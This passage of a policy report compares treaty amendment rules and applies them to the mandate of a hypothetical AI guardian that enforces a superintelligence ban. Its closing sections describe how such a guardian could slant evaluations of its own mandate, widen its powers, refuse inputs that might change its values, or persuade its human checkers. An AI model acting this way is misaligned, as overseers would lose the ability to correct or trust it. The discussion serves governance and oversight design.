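The parties used the procedure at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, according to the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*. Some adjustments were drastic. The original text required industrialized countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. The 1990 adjustments required a complete phase-out by 2000, and the 1992 adjustments moved the deadline up to 1996. In 2007 the parties sped up the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a common substitute,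 in developing countries, and UNEP records that this adjustment was in force the following year.

The protocol also has an ordinary amendment procedure, which requires ratification. The parties used both procedures at a meeting in London on 29 June 1990. The adjustments took effect 251 days later, on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment took effect after 773 days, on 10 August 1992, and a United Nations handbook on the protocol notes that the old text still applied to states that had not ratified the amendment. Later adjustments took about as long as the first. Those of December 1995 entered into force for all parties after 242 days, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

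The same governments adopted both London texts at one meeting and for the same purpose, so comparing them shows how much ratification hinders updating about as clearly as treaty practice allows. The comparison is still imperfect because the amendment also brought new chemicals under control and set up a fund for developing countries.

The adjustments disprove the claim that states accept easy procedures only for trivial matters. In 1987 governments agreed that a majority could impose further cuts on them before they knew how deep the cuts would be. But Helfer gives several reasons not to credit the procedure alone:

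- Up to the time he wrote, the parties had adopted every adjustment by consensus. He infers that the benefits exceeded the costs for all of them, and points out that nobody had tested such procedures on states that were deeply divided.
- Chemical companies had developed affordable substitutes.
- The protocol bans trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, which made staying out expensive.
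- Developing countries received money and technology, and could lose them. When Mauritania failed to comply, the other parties took away its developing-country status and the benefits that went with it.

*What Is the Montreal Protocol*, an online explainer, puts the aid at more than 8,600 projects worth over $3.9 billion. A government that receives help to replace its refrigerators is in a different position from one asked to give up a weapon under a treaty.

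The parties also kept ratification for the more serious step of bringing new groups of chemicals under control. They have done this through the protocol's five amendments, most recently in 2016, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The CWC lets parties add a chemical without ratification. The difference makes sense because the CWC's ban on weapons already covers an unlisted poison, whereas a chemical outside the Montreal Protocol is legal to make and sell. Drafters of both treaties provided an easier procedure for changes within what the parties had already agreed to.

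### What research on treaty design adds

A handful of well-known treaties may be unrepresentative, so the political scientist Barbara Koremenos took a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and recorded what their clauses provide. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2020) reports that the typical agreement in the sample has a finite duration, which forces the parties to decide at some point whether to continue. None of the main weapons treaties in the table still has an expiry date. Only the NPT ever had one, and its parties removed it.

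Her article *Contracting around International Uncertainty* uses a formal model to predict when states will choose a finite duration, then tests the predictions on a random sample of international agreements. States choose it more often when the future is uncertain and when they dislike risk, and less often when it is burdensome. Her results make the selection problem harder to dismiss, because if drafters choose the clause to suit the circumstances, those circumstances may also explain much of what happens later.

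Most of this research focuses more on what treaties say than on what states then do, as Helfer complains in *Flexibility in International Agreements*. He lists ways of escaping a rule, from self-serving interpretation to plain noncompliance, that no sample of treaty texts would reveal. He cites a study of 142 treaties in which 60% had a withdrawal clause but more than half of the security agreements did not. He adds that most of these treaties are bilateral, and that withdrawal clauses seem more common in multilateral ones.

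The survey of 691 environmental agreements is an exception, because it also counted how often states had amended them up to 2015.

| Amendment rule | Average number of amendments per treaty |
|---|---|
| A majority adopts; binds only states that accept | 2.75 |
| A majority adopts; binds everyone, or dissenters must leave | 1.40 |
| Every party must agree at each stage | 0.87 |
| Every party must agree to the text; binds only states that accept | 0.62 |
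| No amendment procedure | 0.10 |

Treaties whose parties can adopt an amendment by majority change more often, and those that also let dissenters stay out change most often. The physical protection convention has that design, and the BWC comes close to it. But treaties with majority rules are also larger, with a median of 30 to 38 parties compared with 8 to 13 for the others. Many of the majority procedures also apply only to technical annexes. Only 16 of the 491 procedures could bind a state that objects and does not leave. Most of these covered minor matters, and by 2015 states had never used the few that allowed important changes.

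Helfer's 2007 article also examines what happens after a majority imposes a rule. Ratification is slow and leaves gaps. In September 2001, only four states had ratified the convention against financing terrorism. Within three weeks of that month's attacks on the United States, the Security Council made the convention's core provisions binding on every UN member. But a state that never agreed to a rule is more likely to ignore it, so weaker compliance may cancel the gain in coverage.

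Whether this happens depends on what each state gains by complying. Terrorists can move their money to the country with the weakest controls, so most governments want all the others to comply and have reason to comply themselves. With pollution, each country does better if it leaves the cuts to others, and imposed rules need the support of trade measures or aid. A government that feels threatened probably has a similar incentive under a weapons ban, since it is safest if its rivals disarm and it does not.

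### The case for freezing

Some governments want a treaty text that nobody can reopen, because then nobody can weaken it. The NPT's Soviet negotiators and the opponents of Iran's amendment to the BWC both reasoned roughly this way. On this view, the NPT's amendment clause has worked well.

Helfer's chapter on flexibility supports part of this. He argues that states invest less in a treaty if they expect others to use its flexible provisions to escape their duties. This matters especially for disarmament, where the investment is hard to reverse. A country that has destroyed its stockpile and dismissed its weapons scientists needs to know that its neighbours can't easily vote themselves an exemption.

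Updates can also loosen a treaty. Two of the three sets of technical changes to the CWC relaxed a rule. If the NPT itself had been open for revision in 2026, the nuclear-weapon states would presumably have tried to weaken it, as they weakened the draft of that year's review document.

But the nuclear-weapon states would not necessarily have succeeded in weakening the NPT, because they would have had to win over most of its 191 parties, and most of those want stronger disarmament duties. A failed amendment also leaves the old treaty in force, whereas a conference document that nobody agrees on disappears. A plain two-thirds rule would already protect the text from five governments. The extra vetoes mainly add protection against a majority, which in the NPT has generally wanted to tighten the rules on the nuclear powers.

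Governments can weaken a treaty even when its text is frozen, as the main nuclear exporters did when they exempted India from their condition on full inspections. Governments can also leave a treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Defenders of freezing can cite this as a success for non-proliferation, which it is, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's fixed rules may have contributed to it. American security guarantees and the cost of building a bomb also contributed, and nobody can observe how an easier amendment clause would have changed the number.

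The harm from freezing a provision seems to depend on what the provision says. The BWC's purpose-based ban has needed no amendment in fifty years, because the parties can apply it to new science. The Charter's list of permanent members and the NPT's cut-off date of 1 January 1967 cannot be adapted in this way, and freezing them has protected the states that held permanent seats or nuclear weapons when the texts were written.

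## What carries over to an AI guardian, and what does not

Campaigners against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every cognitive task, have drafted treaties modelled on arms control. These drafts bind states and leave enforcement to governments and human inspectors, and none sets up an AI guardian. They limit a technology that changes much faster than nerve agents or reactors, which makes the limits hard to keep up to date. Anyone writing a guardian's mandate would face the same problem.

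### Amendment clauses in draft AI treaties

Three of the drafts limit the computation a developer may use to train an AI system, each starting with a ceiling of 10²⁴ arithmetic steps (floating-point operations, or FLOP). The ceiling has to fall over time because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation.

The earliest draft is Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). It says the thresholds will need updating but has no amendment clause. The parties would review the thresholds at a yearly conference, but the draft gives no voting rule for it. An international agency would eventually adjust them, but the parties promise only to negotiate in good faith about creating that agency. Until the agency existed, the Vienna Convention's defaults would presumably apply, so a state that refused a lower ceiling could keep the old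 one. The draft takes some principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), but it uses neither treaty's amendment clause.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a much fuller draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, controls every change:

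- A technical body proposes new thresholds and definitions, and either government can veto them.
- If waiting would be a security risk, the head of the technical body can change a threshold at once. The change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it.
- Amendments to the main text take effect when both governments agree. Other parties may send recommendations, which the Council must consider but need not adopt.

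MIRI's draft does not require the other parties to ratify amendments, so two governments could rewrite the others' obligations. The draft cites the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention, Article XV of the CWC and the Outer Space Treaty, which states have supplemented with new treaties but never amended. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the amendment process as borrowed from agreements such as the NPT and the CWC. But under both treaties any party can propose an amendment and a third of the parties can force a conference, and the draft gives the other parties neither power.

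In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement is most flexible when few parties must consent to a change. If each Council member has a veto and independently approves a change with 95% probability, two members both approve it about 90% of the time, but fifteen all approve it only about 46% of the time. The Council can admit more members, but each one would make the agreement harder to update.

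The third draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Its Council has fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, but none has a veto. If the Council cannot reach consensus on a new threshold within 24 hours, it decides by majority. Only ten members need to be present, so six votes could change a threshold worldwide.

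The main text is much harder to change. A third of the parties must support considering an amendment, and every party must accept it. But if the Council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. The CWC also has a 90-day silence procedure, but only for technical changes, and an objection leads to a vote. In this draft, a single objection defeats the amendment, but silence can apparently change even the treaty's purposes, so an amendment could pass because nobody was paying attention.

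The annotations say this clause follows the NPT's rigid amendment procedure, which they describe as approval by a majority of all the parties. They leave out the vetoes held by about 33 states, which are the main reason the procedure is rigid. The annotations say that their writers are not well versed in international law and that the text is only an illustration.

| Draft | Who changes the thresholds | Who changes the main text | Who can block a change to the main text | Notice to withdraw |
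|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | A future agency | No clause | Each state, for itself, under the default rules | 6 months |
| Scher and colleagues | The technical body, subject to Council vetoes | The Council, by consensus | The United States or China | 12 months |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | A majority of the Council | All the parties | Any party | 12 months |

None of these drafts covers a guardian, and the essays that discuss guardians do not work out an amendment clause. The conclusions about guardians below are therefore this report's inferences from the treaty record, except where the text cites a source.

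### Leaving the treaty

A state can leave a treaty that no longer suits it. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, because they feared an attack by Russia, which never joined the treaty. The treaty requires six months' notice, so their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. A state that is at war when the six months end must stay until the war is over. Ukraine could not leave under that rule and declared that it was suspending the treaty instead.

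These withdrawals weakened the ban when armies most wanted the weapon. But the right to leave also protects minorities, because it gives the majority a reason to compromise.

MIRI's two drafts keep the right to withdraw in name only. A departing state must hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other states may still sabotage or bomb its facilities if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond anything they readily found in past withdrawal clauses. They also mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips.

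People who objected to a global guardian might have no way to leave its control. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance could easily watch everyone else, stop rivals from forming and prevent people from settling space beyond its reach. Most people today cannot decide for themselves whether to stay in a treaty either. A Finn who wanted to keep the mine ban could only vote against the government that left it. But Finns can later elect a government that would rejoin, and nobody outside Finland can stop them.

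If nobody can leave, amendment is the only lawful remedy for a bad rule, so an amendment clause as hard to use as the NPT's would do more harm in a guardian's mandate than it does in the NPT. A fixed term could partly replace the right to leave, and Forethought notes that treaties enforced by AI need not last indefinitely. But a mandate that expires can lapse when people most need it, as the NPT could have if it had needed periodic renewal.

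### Strict enforcement

States often keep a treaty working by not enforcing it strictly. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention let the United States and Russia finish destroying their stockpiles after the 2012 deadline. A guardian ordered to enforce that deadline would have had to act against two nuclear powers that were already destroying their weapons under inspection.

Strict enforcement would also stop the rules from developing through practice. An enforcer that read the UN Charter literally would have annulled the first Security Council resolution on which a permanent member abstained. That would have ended the practice of passing resolutions despite such abstentions before other states could accept it.

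Loose enforcement is also risky, because catching secret programmes like the Soviet biological weapons programme is the main reason to want a guardian. So the mandate would have to define what the guardian may tolerate. It could specify who may extend a deadline, for how long, and what the late party must report in the meantime. It could also let the parties agree on interpretations that the guardian must follow, just as members of the Biological Weapons Convention have agreed on interpretations at their review conferences. However, drafters will not foresee every case, and diplomats have often been most useful in unforeseen ones.

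### One enforcer and two sets of rules

Where an amendment binds only the states that accept it, a guardian could track which states have accepted which amendments more easily than a foreign ministry can. But if a hundred states ban a machine and the rest do not, its makers can move to a state that still allows it, and the guardian would have to protect a factory on one side of a border while closing an identical one on the other.

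The rule that a change binds only the states that accept it still makes sense for extra duties states take on voluntarily, such as those in the Additional Protocol for nuclear safeguards, because one state can accept more inspection whether or not its neighbour does. For the ban itself, a mandate would have to bind every state or risk protecting those that refuse, so it matters more which states can outvote the others.

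### A guardian with influence over its own mandate

Someone has to evaluate a proposed change, and the evaluation can decide the outcome. Russia, for example, eventually dropped from its proposal the one group of chemicals that the CWC's secretariat had doubts about. If a guardian evaluated changes to its own mandate, it could favour those that widened its reach and find faults in the others. It could do this without lying, by choosing which facts to report, because it would usually know far more than the delegates.

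A guardian gains similar influence by interpreting its mandate. The AI that settles disputes in Forethought's scheme could also rule that an amendment conflicted with the mandate's core and needed a harder procedure. India's Supreme Court did much the same in 1973, when it held that Parliament could not amend the basic structure of the constitution. It has since struck down amendments on that ground. Many Indians think the court was right, but it gained a say over amendments that the constitution's text had not given it.

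*AGI and Lock-in* suggests a safeguard against drift in a guardian's values. For a difficult decision, the institution could start several copies of the original system, brief each one differently, and let them debate the answer. It could also take a majority vote among many systems with slightly different backgrounds. This would remove random errors but not a bias that all the copies share, and they would probably share the founders' assumptions.

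The essay also says that a very cautious institution could keep its AI systems away from any input that might change their values. An argument for amending the mandate is such an input, so a guardian built this way might refuse to consider it.

### Which government has ratified

An AI guardian must determine whose consent counts before it can tell which rules are in force. It could not leave that question unresolved, as diplomats did in the 1965 dispute over China's ratification.

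States have not followed any consistent rule that an AI guardian could apply to decide who succeeds a state or represents it. Egypt and Syria merged in 1958, and when they separated in 1961, Syria took back its UN seat without a new application. Russia kept the Soviet Union's seat, but in 1992 the UN refused to let Serbia and Montenegro keep Yugoslavia's, and they joined as a new member in 2000. After the 2021 military coup in Myanmar and Taliban victory in Afghanistan, the UN put off deciding who represented either country.

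Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement without joining it, as it has done with the NPT. This would settle Taiwan's duties but not whether it has a vote.

Digital signatures would help against forgery, since they can prove that a message was signed with a particular ministry's key. But if officers seized the ministry, a valid signature would not prove that they had the right to use the key.

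States could also multiply their votes. In 1945 the Soviet Union obtained separate UN seats for two of its republics, Ukraine and Byelorussia. If an amendment needs two thirds of 193 parties, 65 states can block it. If one party then splits into five that all vote alike, there are 197 parties and blocking takes 66 states, but the bloc has gained four votes.

Each way of deciding who may vote on an amendment has a drawback. The guardian would be choosing who can amend its own mandate, while a majority of the parties could disqualify its opponents. A mandate could fix the list of voters on the day a proposal circulates, as the NPT does for the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors who hold a veto. This would stop anyone from creating states to gain votes during the campaign, but a government could still fall before it ratified.

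The damage depends heavily on the number of vetoes. If an amendment needs 129 ratifications, a dispute about one ordinary state matters only when exactly 128 others have ratified, but a dispute about a veto holder always matters.

### A new technology under four procedures

Suppose a mandate with 193 parties bans weapons that could kill millions, whatever the technology. It also lists technologies that owners must declare and open to the guardian's inspectors. A company then starts selling a desktop machine that assembles complete virus genomes. The ban already covers anyone who uses the machine to make such a weapon, but the guardian can't routinely inspect the machines because they aren't on the list.

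Several governments propose to add an AI guardian. The table applies four existing amendment procedures to their proposal. There would be five veto holders under the UN Charter's rule and 33 under the NPT's.

| Procedure | Who can block the change | Minimum time | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter, Article 108 | Any of five states, or any 65 that do not vote yes or do not ratify | None fixed; the fastest amendment took 623 days from adoption | All 193 |
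| NPT, Article VIII | Any of 33 states, or any 97 that do not vote yes or do not ratify | None fixed; nobody has completed the procedure | Only states that ratify, at least 97 |
| CWC, amendment | Any state that votes no, or any that votes yes and then does not ratify | 90 days, plus the time that at least 97 states need to ratify | All 193 |
| CWC, technical change | No single state; 65 no votes if every state votes | Just over 90 days if the Council acts at once and shortens the final wait; normally up to 360; 600 in the disputed Novichok case | All 193 |

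The company's home government would probably resist. Under Article 108 it could stop the listing only if it were one of the five permanent members of the Security Council or found 64 allies. Under the NPT's clause it would have a veto if it were on the Board. Otherwise it could decline to ratify the amendment, which would make it an attractive place to build the machines. It could defeat a CWC amendment by attending and voting no. On the technical track its objection could delay the listing by some months, but to block it, it would have to persuade a third of the states voting.

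Suppose the sponsors also want the guardian to enter any building without notice and disable unregistered machines. They argue that this only updates the inspection rules, because the machines are easy to hide. Under the CWC's wording, the Council would first judge whether the change was technical. If 28 of its 41 members recommended the change and nobody objected within 90 days, the guardian would get these powers.

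A change that widens the guardian's powers should not count as technical. The parties can correct a bad list entry by changing the list again, but a guardian with wider powers may be able to prevent them from reversing the change. The CWC's drafters had a similar worry when they kept challenge inspections out of the faster procedure. A mandate should therefore define "technical" by what a change does. The faster procedure should never alter where the guardian may go, what force it may use, what information it may collect or who may amend the mandate.

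Even this would leave a gap, because the parties could extend a power by adding to a list, without changing the wording of the power itself. If they listed ordinary computers, a guardian that may inspect listed technologies could enter nearly every home. One remedy is to require the slower procedure for any addition that would increase the number of sites open to inspection by more than, say, a tenth. The figure is arbitrary, but a numerical limit is harder to evade than a rule that depends on whether a change is "technical".

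### Six hundred days of AI progress

The Novichok entries took 600 days from proposal to entry into force. The chemicals hardly changed in that time, but AI systems would have.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI system to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. Over 600 days it would fall by a factor of about six, so a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to about 1.6 × 10²³ to keep out the same capability. Progress also comes in jumps. According to the same research, the invention of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, brought about two years' worth of improvement.

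METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a system completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, a rate that would increase it about a hundredfold in 600 days. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a slower doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that systems complete 80% of the time, which would mean growth of about 26 times over the same 600 days. Both projections assume that past trends continue, and METR considers its measurements unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, a length the best systems had reached by spring 2026. The draft treaties would also restrict AI research, which should slow these trends if the restrictions work.

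Even if an undisputed technical change took the full 360 days allowed, the compute ceiling would be about three times too high when it took effect. After 30 days the error would be only about 9%, so the emergency power in MIRI's two drafts addresses a real problem. But in the US–Chinese version, either government can end the emergency measure by withholding approval, and nothing in Article III of either draft stops the official in charge from issuing the same measure again on day 31.

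### A candidate design

The treaty record suggests a combination of rules that no existing treaty has.

| Element | Precedent | Inferred change for a guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Separate procedures for the core and the lists | CWC; Montreal Protocol | Define "technical" by the effect on the guardian's powers |
| Silence as consent for lists | The CWC's 90-day period | Only for additions; a removal needs a vote |
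| Temporary listings | The 30-day power in MIRI's two drafts | Last until the ordinary procedure ends; nobody may renew them |
| A protected core | The parts of the CWC's annexes that the faster procedure cannot change | Includes the guardian's powers and the amendment clause; needs two large majorities some years apart |
| Few permanent vetoes | UN Charter compared with the NPT | Cover only the core and expire unless the parties renew them |
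| Independent technical evaluation | The CWC's Scientific Advisory Board | Scientists can propose changes and have their own access to sites |

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mentions the option of amending each definition by a different procedure, depending on how much the definition matters and how quickly the technology changes. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that an institution can gradually become more stable, so founders could start with a small core and add to it as they gained experience. The risk is that whoever held power when provisions were added would choose what to make permanent.

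Requiring a vote on removals would have somewhat delayed the CWC exemption that laboratories needed for shellfish tests. But approval by silence would be very useful to someone who wants to weaken a ban quietly, and a temporary exemption with a weight limit could cover most urgent cases.

A faction that controlled two thirds of the votes could still capture the mandate by rewriting the lists and, with time, the core. The interval between the two votes on the core would give opponents a chance to win an election or change some minds, but it would not stop a patient majority. Permanent vetoes would stop one, which is one reason the strongest states would demand them. Those states would probably refuse to arm a guardian that others could redirect, so the founders might have to accept a few vetoes over the core to get a mandate at all. Limiting the vetoes to the core would be better than allowing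 them over everything, because most updates would not touch the core.

Sponsors could misuse the technical track by dividing a large change into many small ones, each too minor for anyone to oppose. They could also submit so many proposals that small foreign ministries stopped reading them, and their silence would no longer mean consent. It would help to limit how many proposals can be pending at once and how far the lists can expand each year. Both limits would be a nuisance in a year with several real discoveries, when the parties might have to rely on temporary listings.

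**Manipulation by the guardian.** If only the guardian could enter the sites, the independent scientists would get all their evidence from it. Human inspectors would therefore have to keep their own right of entry, even if they were slower and worse at the work. This may not be enough, because a system able to police the whole world might also be able to persuade the people who check it, or might hold back a finding until a vote was near.

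Past treaties offer little guidance on preventing manipulation by the guardian, because the bodies that carry out treaties have always been weaker than the states that created them. Governments can refuse to fund the CWC's secretariat or turn its inspectors away at the border, but they could not do that to a guardian strong enough to enforce a ban on all of them. The amendment clause would therefore work only if the guardian had been built to obey it.
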